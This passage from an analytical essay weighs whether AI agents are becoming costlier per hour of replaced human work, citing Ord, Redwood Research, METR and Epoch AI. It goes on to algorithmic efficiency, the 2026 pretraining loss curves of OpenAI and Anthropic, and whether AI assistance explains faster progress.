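Laber and colleagues compared models by size instead of release date. They gave five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, simple problems of adjustable length, such as adding a list of numbers. Success rates fell exponentially as the lists grew, much as in Ord's half-life model. The list length at which success faded rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest, or 1.6-fold for each doubling of model size. The larger models did not use noticeably fewer tokens for their correct answers. The models are small by current standards and the problems are easy, but the finding agrees with AISI's on harder work. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, while token savings were uneven.

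AISI's data also suggest why returns look logarithmic. Across its hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose as a power of the time a person would take, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times the tokens. If a benchmark's task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from minutes to days, each tenfold increase in token budget brings an equal additional share of the tasks within reach, and the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget. The length of the tasks within reach, however, grows nearly in proportion to the budget.

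The exponent is provisional. AISI's own rough examples, thousands of tokens for a minute-long task and millions for an hour-long one, imply a much steeper rise, though that would still be a power law and not an exponential. The cheapest successful run is also only a lower bound on a customer's cost, because the customer pays for failed runs too.

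## Whether the most capable agents are becoming less affordable

According to AISI's figures, a task ten times as long takes an agent five to ten times the tokens, but paying a person to do it also costs ten times as much. A growing bill therefore doesn't show that agents are becoming more expensive relative to human labour. The better measure is the hourly cost, the cost of having an agent complete a task divided by the hours a skilled person would need. Dividing that by the person's hourly wage gives the cost ratio. An agent that spends $30 on a five-hour task has an hourly cost of $6 and, if an engineer costs $120 an hour, a cost ratio of 5%.

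The dispute is about whether the hourly cost rises, holds or falls as time horizons lengthen. If horizons and the cost of the hardest tasks both grew tenfold a year, the cost per hour of work replaced would stay the same. If the cost of those tasks instead grew twentyfold a year, the hourly cost would double each year.

### Three prices that people confuse

Suppose the best model has a one-hour horizon last year and a ten-hour horizon this year. These numbers are invented:

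| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour task, cheapest model that can do it | $10 | $2 |
| One-hour task, best model | $10 | $15 |
| Task at the best model's horizon | $10 | $80 |
| Hourly cost at the horizon | $10 | $8 |

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen by 80%, the price of using the best model has risen by 50%, and the hardest task costs eight times as much. An hour of replaced work is still 20% cheaper. Any one of the first three rows, even if quoted accurately, can give the wrong impression of the fourth.

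The first row doesn't represent the other rows because new models also reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price, as METR (2026) points out in a July note on measures of ability.

### Ord's reading of METR's cost curves

The concern about hourly costs comes from Ord's December 2025 essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He notes that over the seven years of METR's trend, models' parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset some of this growth, but he thinks it plausible that costs still grew exponentially, perhaps faster than time horizons. If so, the METR trend, like Formula 1, would show what is possible rather than what is practical.

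He asked METR for its costs but couldn't use the totals, because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to. He instead used a chart of time horizon against cost, with both axes logarithmic, that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. Points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1 on such a chart, because twice the money buys twice the task length. Human engineers follow a nearly straight line at about $120 an hour, while the agents' curves rise, then bend and flatten.

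For each agent, Ord found the line of constant hourly cost that just touches the curve. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot, where the agent's hourly cost is lowest. Sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. The average return peaks at the sweet spot. Marginal returns begin to diminish a little earlier, although Ord describes the sweet spot as the point where they begin to do so. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He accepts that the 10% figure is arbitrary.

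Costs were much higher towards the flat end of the curves. Grok 4's cost rose from $0.40 an hour to $13. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. That is about $10 and $240 per task, so tasks less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as an engineer.

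Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses of agents would lag further and further behind the METR trend.

He acknowledged several weaknesses. The chart covered only a handful of models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or fit a trend line. Some curves jumped at the end because the models did not submit their answers until then. METR had also estimated the prices of the newer OpenAI models from those of o1, an expensive older model, so their true costs might be several times lower. This last problem could seriously weaken the evidence for the trend, because o3 and GPT-5 were the expensive models with long horizons. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, still showed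 the correlation, but with a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others.

### The reply from Redwood Research

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published two responses. In the first, which is conceptual, Greenblatt (2026, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*) separates two reasons for a rising bill. An agent may be doing bigger tasks at the same cost per hour of human work, or it may be spending more per hour of human work. Only the second brings it closer to the point where a person is cheaper. He expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do, and then much faster near the limit of its ability, though he drew his curves with made-up data. With a better model, costs stay proportional up to longer tasks. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions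 such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The second response tests the idea on METR's public records. Redwood Research estimated the cost of each run from its token count and divided it by the human cost of the task in METR's data. For each model, it used successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. The median cost ratio for recent leading models was roughly 3%, or about $3.60 for each hour the task would take an engineer paid $120 an hour. The ratio showed no upward trend across successive models.

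It also calculated an "affordable" horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a spending limit. Without a limit, this horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. With spending capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of what a human would cost, it doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. If developers had achieved longer horizons by spending more and more per hour of work, progress under the tightest cap would have been clearly slower.

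### A long task's budget divided by a shorter horizon

To explain the disagreement, Redwood Research points out that the horizontal axis of METR's chart shows a cap on spending per task. METR counts any run that hasn't finished within the cap as a failure. The 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so successes on very long tasks raise it.

Suppose an agent completes half of all two-hour tasks, at $2 each, and occasionally completes an eight-hour task for $20. If spending is capped at $10 per task, the eight-hour successes become failures, and the fitted horizon drops from two hours to, say, 90 minutes. Restoring the two-hour horizon requires a $20 cap. Dividing $20 by two hours gives $10 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost only $1 an hour.

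GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a spending cap above $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. Across models, Redwood Research found that calculations like Ord's overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

The diagnosis is convincing, but one cannot use those multiples to correct the $350 figure for o3. Redwood used the budget needed to reach 95% of each model's unrestricted horizon, not the saturation point, and compared it with a median, which ignores how expensive the costliest successes were. The upward trend is in doubt because of the borrowed o1 prices and because the overstatement varies so much between models. An overstatement of the same size for every model would leave the trend intact.

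Ord's figure is the amount a customer must be willing to spend on any one task to get the headline horizon, not the price of a typical hour of work. It could still matter to a company that can't tell in advance which tasks will be expensive.

### How far the 3% figure holds up

The most obvious objection to the reply is that it counts successful runs, and agents probably succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Customers pay for failures too. With a success rate *p*, and independent attempts, the expected cost of one success is

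cost of a successful run + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × cost of a failed run

At the 50% horizon, an agent fails about once for every success, so the cost of each success should include the cost of one failure. If a success costs 3% of the human wage, a failed run would have to cost 32 times as much as a successful one for the total to equal the wage. When Redwood Research repeated its analysis with failures included, the medians rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but changed little for most other models. Counting only successes can make the 3% figure too low, but the bias would have to be extreme for agents to cost as much as people.

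Retrying doesn't work as well as the formula implies, though, because attempts are not independent. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed third and a company allows up to three attempts per task. It would then complete 62.5% of the tasks, rather than the 87.5% expected if attempts were independent, and people would have to do the other 37.5%. If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would, the agent's work adds about 6%, so the company spends 43% of what it would have spent on people alone, mostly on wages for the tasks the agent failed. Spending ten minutes reviewing each two-hour task would add another 8% of the original wage bill, more than the agent itself costs.

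A low token price doesn't make an agent a cheap replacement for a worker, but the remaining expense comes from unreliability rather than from compute. This agrees with Redwood's main claim that cost is not a separate barrier on top of capability.

The human times used in the ratio are also uncertain. METR thinks they are probably too long for an expert doing familiar work, because the people it timed had little context, much like new hires. If an experienced employee would need a third of the time, the ratio is 9% instead of 3%. As with the horizons, a uniform error of this kind would not change the trend.

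The token prices are rough. METR's records give only a total token count for each run, so Redwood Research used the simple average of each model's input and output prices, which assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens. Coding agents usually read far more than they write, and input tokens are cheaper, so this average is more likely to overstate costs than understate them. The prices came from a reseller, which in one case charged twice as much as the developer. Where METR had recorded the exact cost of a run, the estimates were reasonably close to it.

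It is harder to account for differences between scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. METR chooses a scaffold to suit each model, so a more economical scaffold could hide a rise in the cost of the model itself. Redwood found no data with the scaffold held fixed, but argues that the differences would have to change costs many times over to affect the trend. The distinction hardly matters to customers, who save money whether the model or the scaffold becomes cheaper to run.

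The result with capped spending is the strongest part of the reply, because a run counts only if it succeeds and stays under the cap. But the tightest caps exclude some models, so fewer points support those lines. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the analysis can't establish what the week-long tasks of late 2026 cost. It does show that on well-defined software tasks of up to several hours, longer horizons did not come from higher spending per hour of work.

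### Where people are still cheaper

METR's tasks end in success or failure, but in much research and engineering, further work always yields a slightly better result. On that kind of work, an agent's hourly cost can exceed a person's. METR (2026) measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Using interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind past entries, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

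METR then let six models work on the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 per run. It defined the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of zero, because their apparent improvements vanished when METR re-tested them. The other four ranged from $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. A careful buyer would switch to people even earlier, once another dollar spent on the agent bought less improvement than a dollar spent on wages.

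These curves flatten as Ord described, so each model's last gains in performance are expensive. But the newest models stayed competitive up to the largest budgets, which is the opposite of agents becoming less affordable over time. The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% speed-up costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. Experiments rather than tokens made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful but doubts that a more efficient one would change the horizons dramatically.

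### Falling prices and rising bills

Everyone in this dispute agrees that a given level of capability quickly gets cheaper. Altman put the decline at tenfold a year. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) give Epoch AI's range as 10 to 1,000 times a year in *The Price of Progress*, but their own estimates are lower.

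The main reason is that they priced whole benchmark runs rather than tokens. A reasoning model can charge less per token and still cost more, because it writes so many more of them. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and these estimates are for models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
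|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× |

The interval for software is so wide that the price may not have fallen. On the science questions, the newest capabilities got cheaper fastest. The price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

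Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses this kind of evidence to answer Ord. All the models in his analysis were the best available when they came out, so the analysis could not show how much cheaper the same abilities later became. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a job that cost $50,000 when an AI system first managed it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that some of the fall may be an artefact of benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

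Over the same period, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The two findings are compatible because the second tracks the record score, which keeps rising. In their example, the price of inference falls tenfold, but the next improvement in score takes 100 times as much inference. Reaching the new record therefore costs ten times what the old record did, even though reaching the old score now costs a tenth as much as before.

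This is better evidence for Ord's concern than his own chart. A benchmark's questions and the cost of having people answer them stay the same, so when the best model costs more to run, its cost relative to people's rises on that test. Higher spending also accounts for some of the progress. When Gundlach and colleagues held price constant, improvement among the best-value models was about half as fast on the science questions, but only 15% to 20% slower on mathematics and software. The smaller effect on software fits Redwood's result, since METR's tasks are mostly software. Customers also don't have to use the best model for questions that a cheaper one can answer.

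Total spending can also rise because people give agents more to do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research staff was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Willison reads OpenAI's chart as showing a median of about $150 in June, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the spending was recently doubling about once a month. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for a junior AI researcher, $600 is half a day's pay. By then, OpenAI's agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked. OpenAI did not publish how many hours of human work the agents replaced, so the cost per hour replaced could have risen, stayed the same or fallen while spending rose fourfold over the summer.

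## Whether efficiency gains offset the rising inputs

Existing capabilities get cheaper partly because researchers find algorithms that need less compute. These algorithms also let a new training run achieve more with the same compute, so they are the main reason to doubt premise 4, the claim that nothing else will make up for slower growth in inputs.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a base year. If methods became three times as efficient between 2025 and 2026, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would have an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 terms. On Ord's figures, training compute grows fourfold each year and the compute needed for a given result falls to a third, so effective compute grows twelvefold. At that rate, a 70-fold increase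 in effective compute, like those between the early GPT models, takes 1.7 years instead of the 3.1 years it would take without efficiency gains.

The threefold figure covers pretraining only. Researchers derive it by adding the date to the 2022 scaling law. A model with *N* parameters, trained *t* years after the base year, counts as having *N*e^(*pt*) parameters, and its *D* tokens of text count as *D*e^(*qt*). They estimate the rates *p* and *q* by fitting the formula to published models. To reach the same loss a year later, a developer can shrink the model by a factor of e^*p* and the text by a factor of e^*q*. Compute is about 6*ND*, so it falls by a factor of e^(*p*+*q*). A threefold fall means *p* + *q* is about 1.1.

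*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a more recent estimate, using a single capability scale that combines many benchmarks. Its rates are higher than those of earlier work but broadly consistent with them. Higher rates are to be expected, because benchmark scores also reflect reasoning training and sometimes a developer's preparation for the tests.

### A constant that keeps shrinking

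Ord's reply that better algorithms only lower a constant is right for any single discovery. The case is different if efficiency keeps improving. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, and put effective compute into the earlier formula for logarithmic returns:

*K* = *a* + *b* ln(*AC*)

If efficiency triples every year, *A* grows as e^(*ht*), with *h* equal to ln 3, and the formula becomes

*K* = *a* + *b* ln *C*₀ + *b*(*g* + *h*)*t*

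Efficiency gains now add *bh* to capability each year, and growth in physical compute adds *bg*. With *g* at 1.39 (fourfold growth) and *h* at 1.10, efficiency accounts for 44% of the yearly gain. If physical compute stopped growing and *h* stayed the same, progress would continue at 44% of its former pace.

That would still be a slowdown, as the critics predict, but a much milder one than "only a constant" suggests. It also depends on *h* persisting if compute stopped growing, which there are reasons to doubt.

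### Improvements that depend on scale

The method behind the threefold figure assumes that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in small models as in large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small models with and without the best-known innovations from 2012 to 2023 and comparing the compute required. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Drawing on other studies, the researchers credited the remaining innovations with less than another tenfold, which put the total for small models under 100-fold. An earlier estimate had put the total gain over the same period at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

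Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer that language models use today. The transformer's loss falls with compute at a steeper exponent, so its advantage widens as models grow. Counting such effects, the researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

Suppose, for illustration, that excess loss falls as *C*^(−0.15) with the old design and *C*^(−0.18) with the new one, and that the two perform equally at some small amount of compute. If a developer uses *m* times that amount on the new design, the old one would need *m*^1.2 times as much to match it. The new design therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor of *m*^0.2, which is 2.5 when *m* is 100 and 16 when *m* is a million. Measured efficiency rises with scale even if nobody discovers anything new.

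A steeper exponent is better than the lower constant Ord describes. But part of what looks like algorithmic progress results from growing compute, and would stop if compute stopped growing.

The switch to transformers can't explain gains since 2019, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Patel and Han (September 2026) credit better data with a 12.0-fold gain from 2019 to 2025 and changes to the models with a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, with data accounting for roughly two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. Some of this work is mundane, such as Raschka's example of working out how much code to put in the training mix.

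If efficiency improves 1.9-fold each year rather than threefold, its share of annual progress falls from 44% to 31%. Freezing compute would therefore slow progress by around a half to two thirds. This estimate doesn't account for the resources that efficiency research itself uses.

### Researchers, experiments and single training runs

Recent evidence for efficiency gains comes from Anthropic. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. If compute for leading runs had grown fourfold a year since then, a run in mid-2026 would have used about 90 times as much as GPT-4, but Anthropic stayed at the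 frontier with less than five times as much.

So a developer can make great progress for three years without increasing the compute in a single run nearly as fast as usual. Kaplan goes further in the post that 机器之心 describes, where he thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Much of the growth in compute apparently now goes to this work rather than to the final training run. A critic can fairly say that efficiency gains result from rising inputs and don't replace them.

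It is less clear that efficiency gains depend on continued growth in compute. If a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute of a leading training run, and that run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a lab with 10²⁷ FLOP of research compute can run 1,000 experiments. That number stays the same whether the training run and research compute both grow tenfold or both stop growing, so a freeze would not by itself reduce the number of experiments. A freeze would still slow efficiency gains if ideas get harder to find, as they have in other technologies, or if the value of the best ideas only becomes apparent at larger scales, as with the transformer.

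The number of researchers is growing too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of notes on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) guesses that capabilities staff increase 1.5- to 2-fold a year, and adds that nobody can train new experts quickly. AI systems could relieve that shortage if they can do the researchers' work. The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are the best public evidence on whether this has begun.

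### OpenAI's loss record

The values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心. The scores are from Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI.

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
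| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

The flat years ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to Mowshowitz, improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 only returned to about GPT-4.5's level. Most of the drop in loss therefore came later in 2026. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

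For METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines, leaving out the unreleased model, and found that the yearly fall steepened from 0.022 to 0.156 in February 2026. The steeper line depends on only a few models. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

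Efficiency may have improved even during the flat years, because a developer can use a better algorithm either to lower the loss or to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI sold GPT-4o for far less than GPT-4, which suggests that it used some of the gains to cut costs.

### A measurement artefact

Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz mentions one possible cause, the change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a piece of code into 300 tokens and the model's loss is 0.90 per token, or 270 nats in total. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 285 longer tokens, the same total gives a loss of 0.947 per token. A model whose total loss was 5% lower would then score 0.90 again, and the chart would not show the improvement.

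If OpenAI did not correct for the change of tokenizer, the flat stretch looks flatter than it was. But that change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The sample itself could also favour recent models. If it contains recent code, newer models have the advantage of having trained on the latest programming libraries, and perhaps on code in the style of their predecessors. But this would lower the loss gradually, so it is a poor explanation for a sudden bend.

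In the post covered by 机器之心, Kaplan describes other ways to change the measured loss. Developers usually shrink the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of pretraining. Changing that schedule can raise the loss without making the model any worse after reinforcement learning, and so can adding a second training objective. Kaplan worries that companies might disguise their progress this way under an agreed limit on loss, but the same choices could also distort loss figures that are recorded honestly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

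None of these effects looks large enough to explain a drop from about 0.90 to 0.73 in one year. The speed-up is therefore probably real, though its exact size is much less certain.

### A backlog of ideas and compute

Some direct evidence supports the explanation from the LessWrong user gw that OpenAI applied two years of research and spare compute in quick succession. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The curve bends at almost exactly that time. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would also have been long enough for another very large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months.

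Larsen and colleagues describe the same mechanism while discussing limits on AI development. If a company keeps finding better algorithms but does not use them in large runs, the gains accumulate. Once it does use them, it can quickly return to near the original trend.

Catching up on unused research could roughly explain how fast OpenAI's loss has fallen recently. If research advances at a constant pace and a company uses none of it for two years, then catches up completely over nine months, it gains 33 months of progress in those nine months. Its loss then falls nearly four times as fast as the long-run trend, even though research never accelerated. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.05 a year on average from GPT-4 to the unreleased model, and the recent rate is about three times that. This is only a consistency check, because any line with a bend is steeper in one part than it is on average.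 Loss also fell quickly when AI systems could hardly help with research, dropping by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in little more than a year at most.

### Faster research with AI

The other explanation is that AI systems are now speeding up the research, but the timing makes it hard to explain how the bend began this way. A model that appeared in March 2026 probably started training in late 2025, and its designers must have settled on their methods before that. The best agents then had time horizons of a few hours. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months longer to show up than improvements to later stages of training.

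Pachocki's forecast also fits poorly with this explanation. Overfeed.news quotes him as saying that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable "as soon as 2027". If AI had already caused the sharp fall of 2026, one would expect him to date the avalanche earlier. AI could still have helped in smaller ways, by writing code or running experiments, and it may have contributed more to the later models than to Spud.

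Techkoll reports that METR found no matching change in capability scores in early 2026, either in the ECI or in METR's own index. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and OpenAI's progress may have shifted from better use of output tokens to better text prediction. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

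A company has a limited number of researchers and chips, so if it moves them from reasoning training to pretraining, one kind of progress speeds up while the other slows down. The table is consistent with this. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely moved. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by another 27 points while the loss fell a great deal. Overall progress could stay steady through such a shift, so a sevenfold speed-up in the rate at which loss falls is not evidence of a sevenfold speed-up in AI research.

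### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's own record on 4 December. It uses different data from OpenAI's, so the two sets of losses are not comparable, but each shows how one company's models changed. These are most of the values that 机器之心 gives:

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
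| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the November model. The second rate may be too high. Companies finish models some time before releasing them, so measuring from one model's release date to another's internal date makes the interval too short.

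Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The contrast may come partly from earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports the backlog explanation, because a company that had kept improving its pretraining would have had little to catch up on, so the decline in its loss should accelerate less.

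Kaplan praises loss as a research tool but warns against treating it as a measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though their losses were the same. In both comparisons, reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference.

### Faster progress at Anthropic and steady progress at Google

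METR's stronger evidence for AI-assisted research is that the pace of Anthropic's capability gains doubled, which it estimated from internal data. METR thinks AI doing AI research probably accounts for more than half of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

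The formula above makes that combination hard to believe. Doubling the yearly gain would require effective compute to grow 144-fold a year instead of twelvefold. If physical compute still grew fourfold, efficiency would have to improve 36-fold a year instead of threefold. A good part of the gain probably came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, which estimates of pretraining efficiency leave out.

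The LessWrong user nostalgebraist takes that idea further in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and nobody attributed this to AIs doing research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Progress in Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may simply have scaled up reasoning training later.

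Late reinforcement learning is a serious alternative explanation, but it has two weaknesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a reasoning mode in February 2025, so the delay must have been in scaling up this training. And it can't explain why Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026, if it did, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's chart with other trend lines. A one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before, fitted about as well as a simple doubling. dprkay also points out that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic had redacted it. With so much of the evidence hidden, outsiders can't do much to check METR's attribution.

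By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and it attributed the unusual strength of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and investment. In late November, however, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The reports conflict less than they seem to, because writing code is only one part of research. If coding takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only 1.25 times as fast.

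AI assistance has probably sped up research at Anthropic, though nobody outside the company can determine by how much. It is a poor explanation for most of the bend in OpenAI's loss.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition would be the chart Raschka asked for, of OpenAI's losses against training compute. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI got the improvement by using more compute. If they lie below it, OpenAI found better methods or data.

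An efficiency gain that grows with scale could be mistaken for a new discovery. OpenAI could check for this by training a small model with its 2026 methods and a large one with its 2023 methods. If the new methods helped the large model much more than the small one, part of the gain would be due to growth in compute.

Reporting loss per character instead of per token, on several sets of text from different periods, would largely settle Ord's worry about measurement. To test for a backlog, OpenAI would need to publish when its researchers found each major improvement and when the company first used it in a large run. If new models relied on old discoveries, that would favour gw's backlog explanation. If discoveries per researcher rose while the compute for experiments stayed constant, that would favour AI assistance. A lab could test the effect of AI assistance directly by randomly assigning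 projects larger or smaller budgets for AI agents and comparing the results.

Waiting would also help. The fall in loss should slow once a backlog runs out, whereas AI assistance should strengthen as the models improve. If its loss fell by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model. But deliberate restraint could spoil this test. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has announced that it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI has proposed common limits on loss. If researchers keep finding improvements during such a pause, the curve will flatten and then drop steeply again, whatever caused the bend of 2026.

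## Rising research effort behind steady progress in other technologies

AI laboratories need more staff and more computing power every year to keep improving at the same pace. Defenders of scaling reply that technology has nearly always worked this way. If steady progress normally takes exponentially growing effort, the same pattern in AI isn't evidence of a faulty method. They use this argument against premise 2, the claim that AI progress is inefficient. People also use it against premise 3, the claim that inputs can't keep multiplying, but it is much weaker there.

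Nintil, a blog on science and technology, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's view that "constant progress in science in response to exponential increases in inputs" should be the null hypothesis, and that it could hardly ever be otherwise. His claim is about science as a whole, and the evidence comes mostly from economics.

### The research effort behind each doubling

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is spending on research and development divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, so spending $10 million at a wage of $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment.

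If a field improves by 5% a year with 100 effective researchers and still improves by 5% a year with 1,000, its research productivity has fallen by 90%, even though its results show no slowdown.

Computer chips followed a similar pattern. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore grew by about 7% a year, and research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

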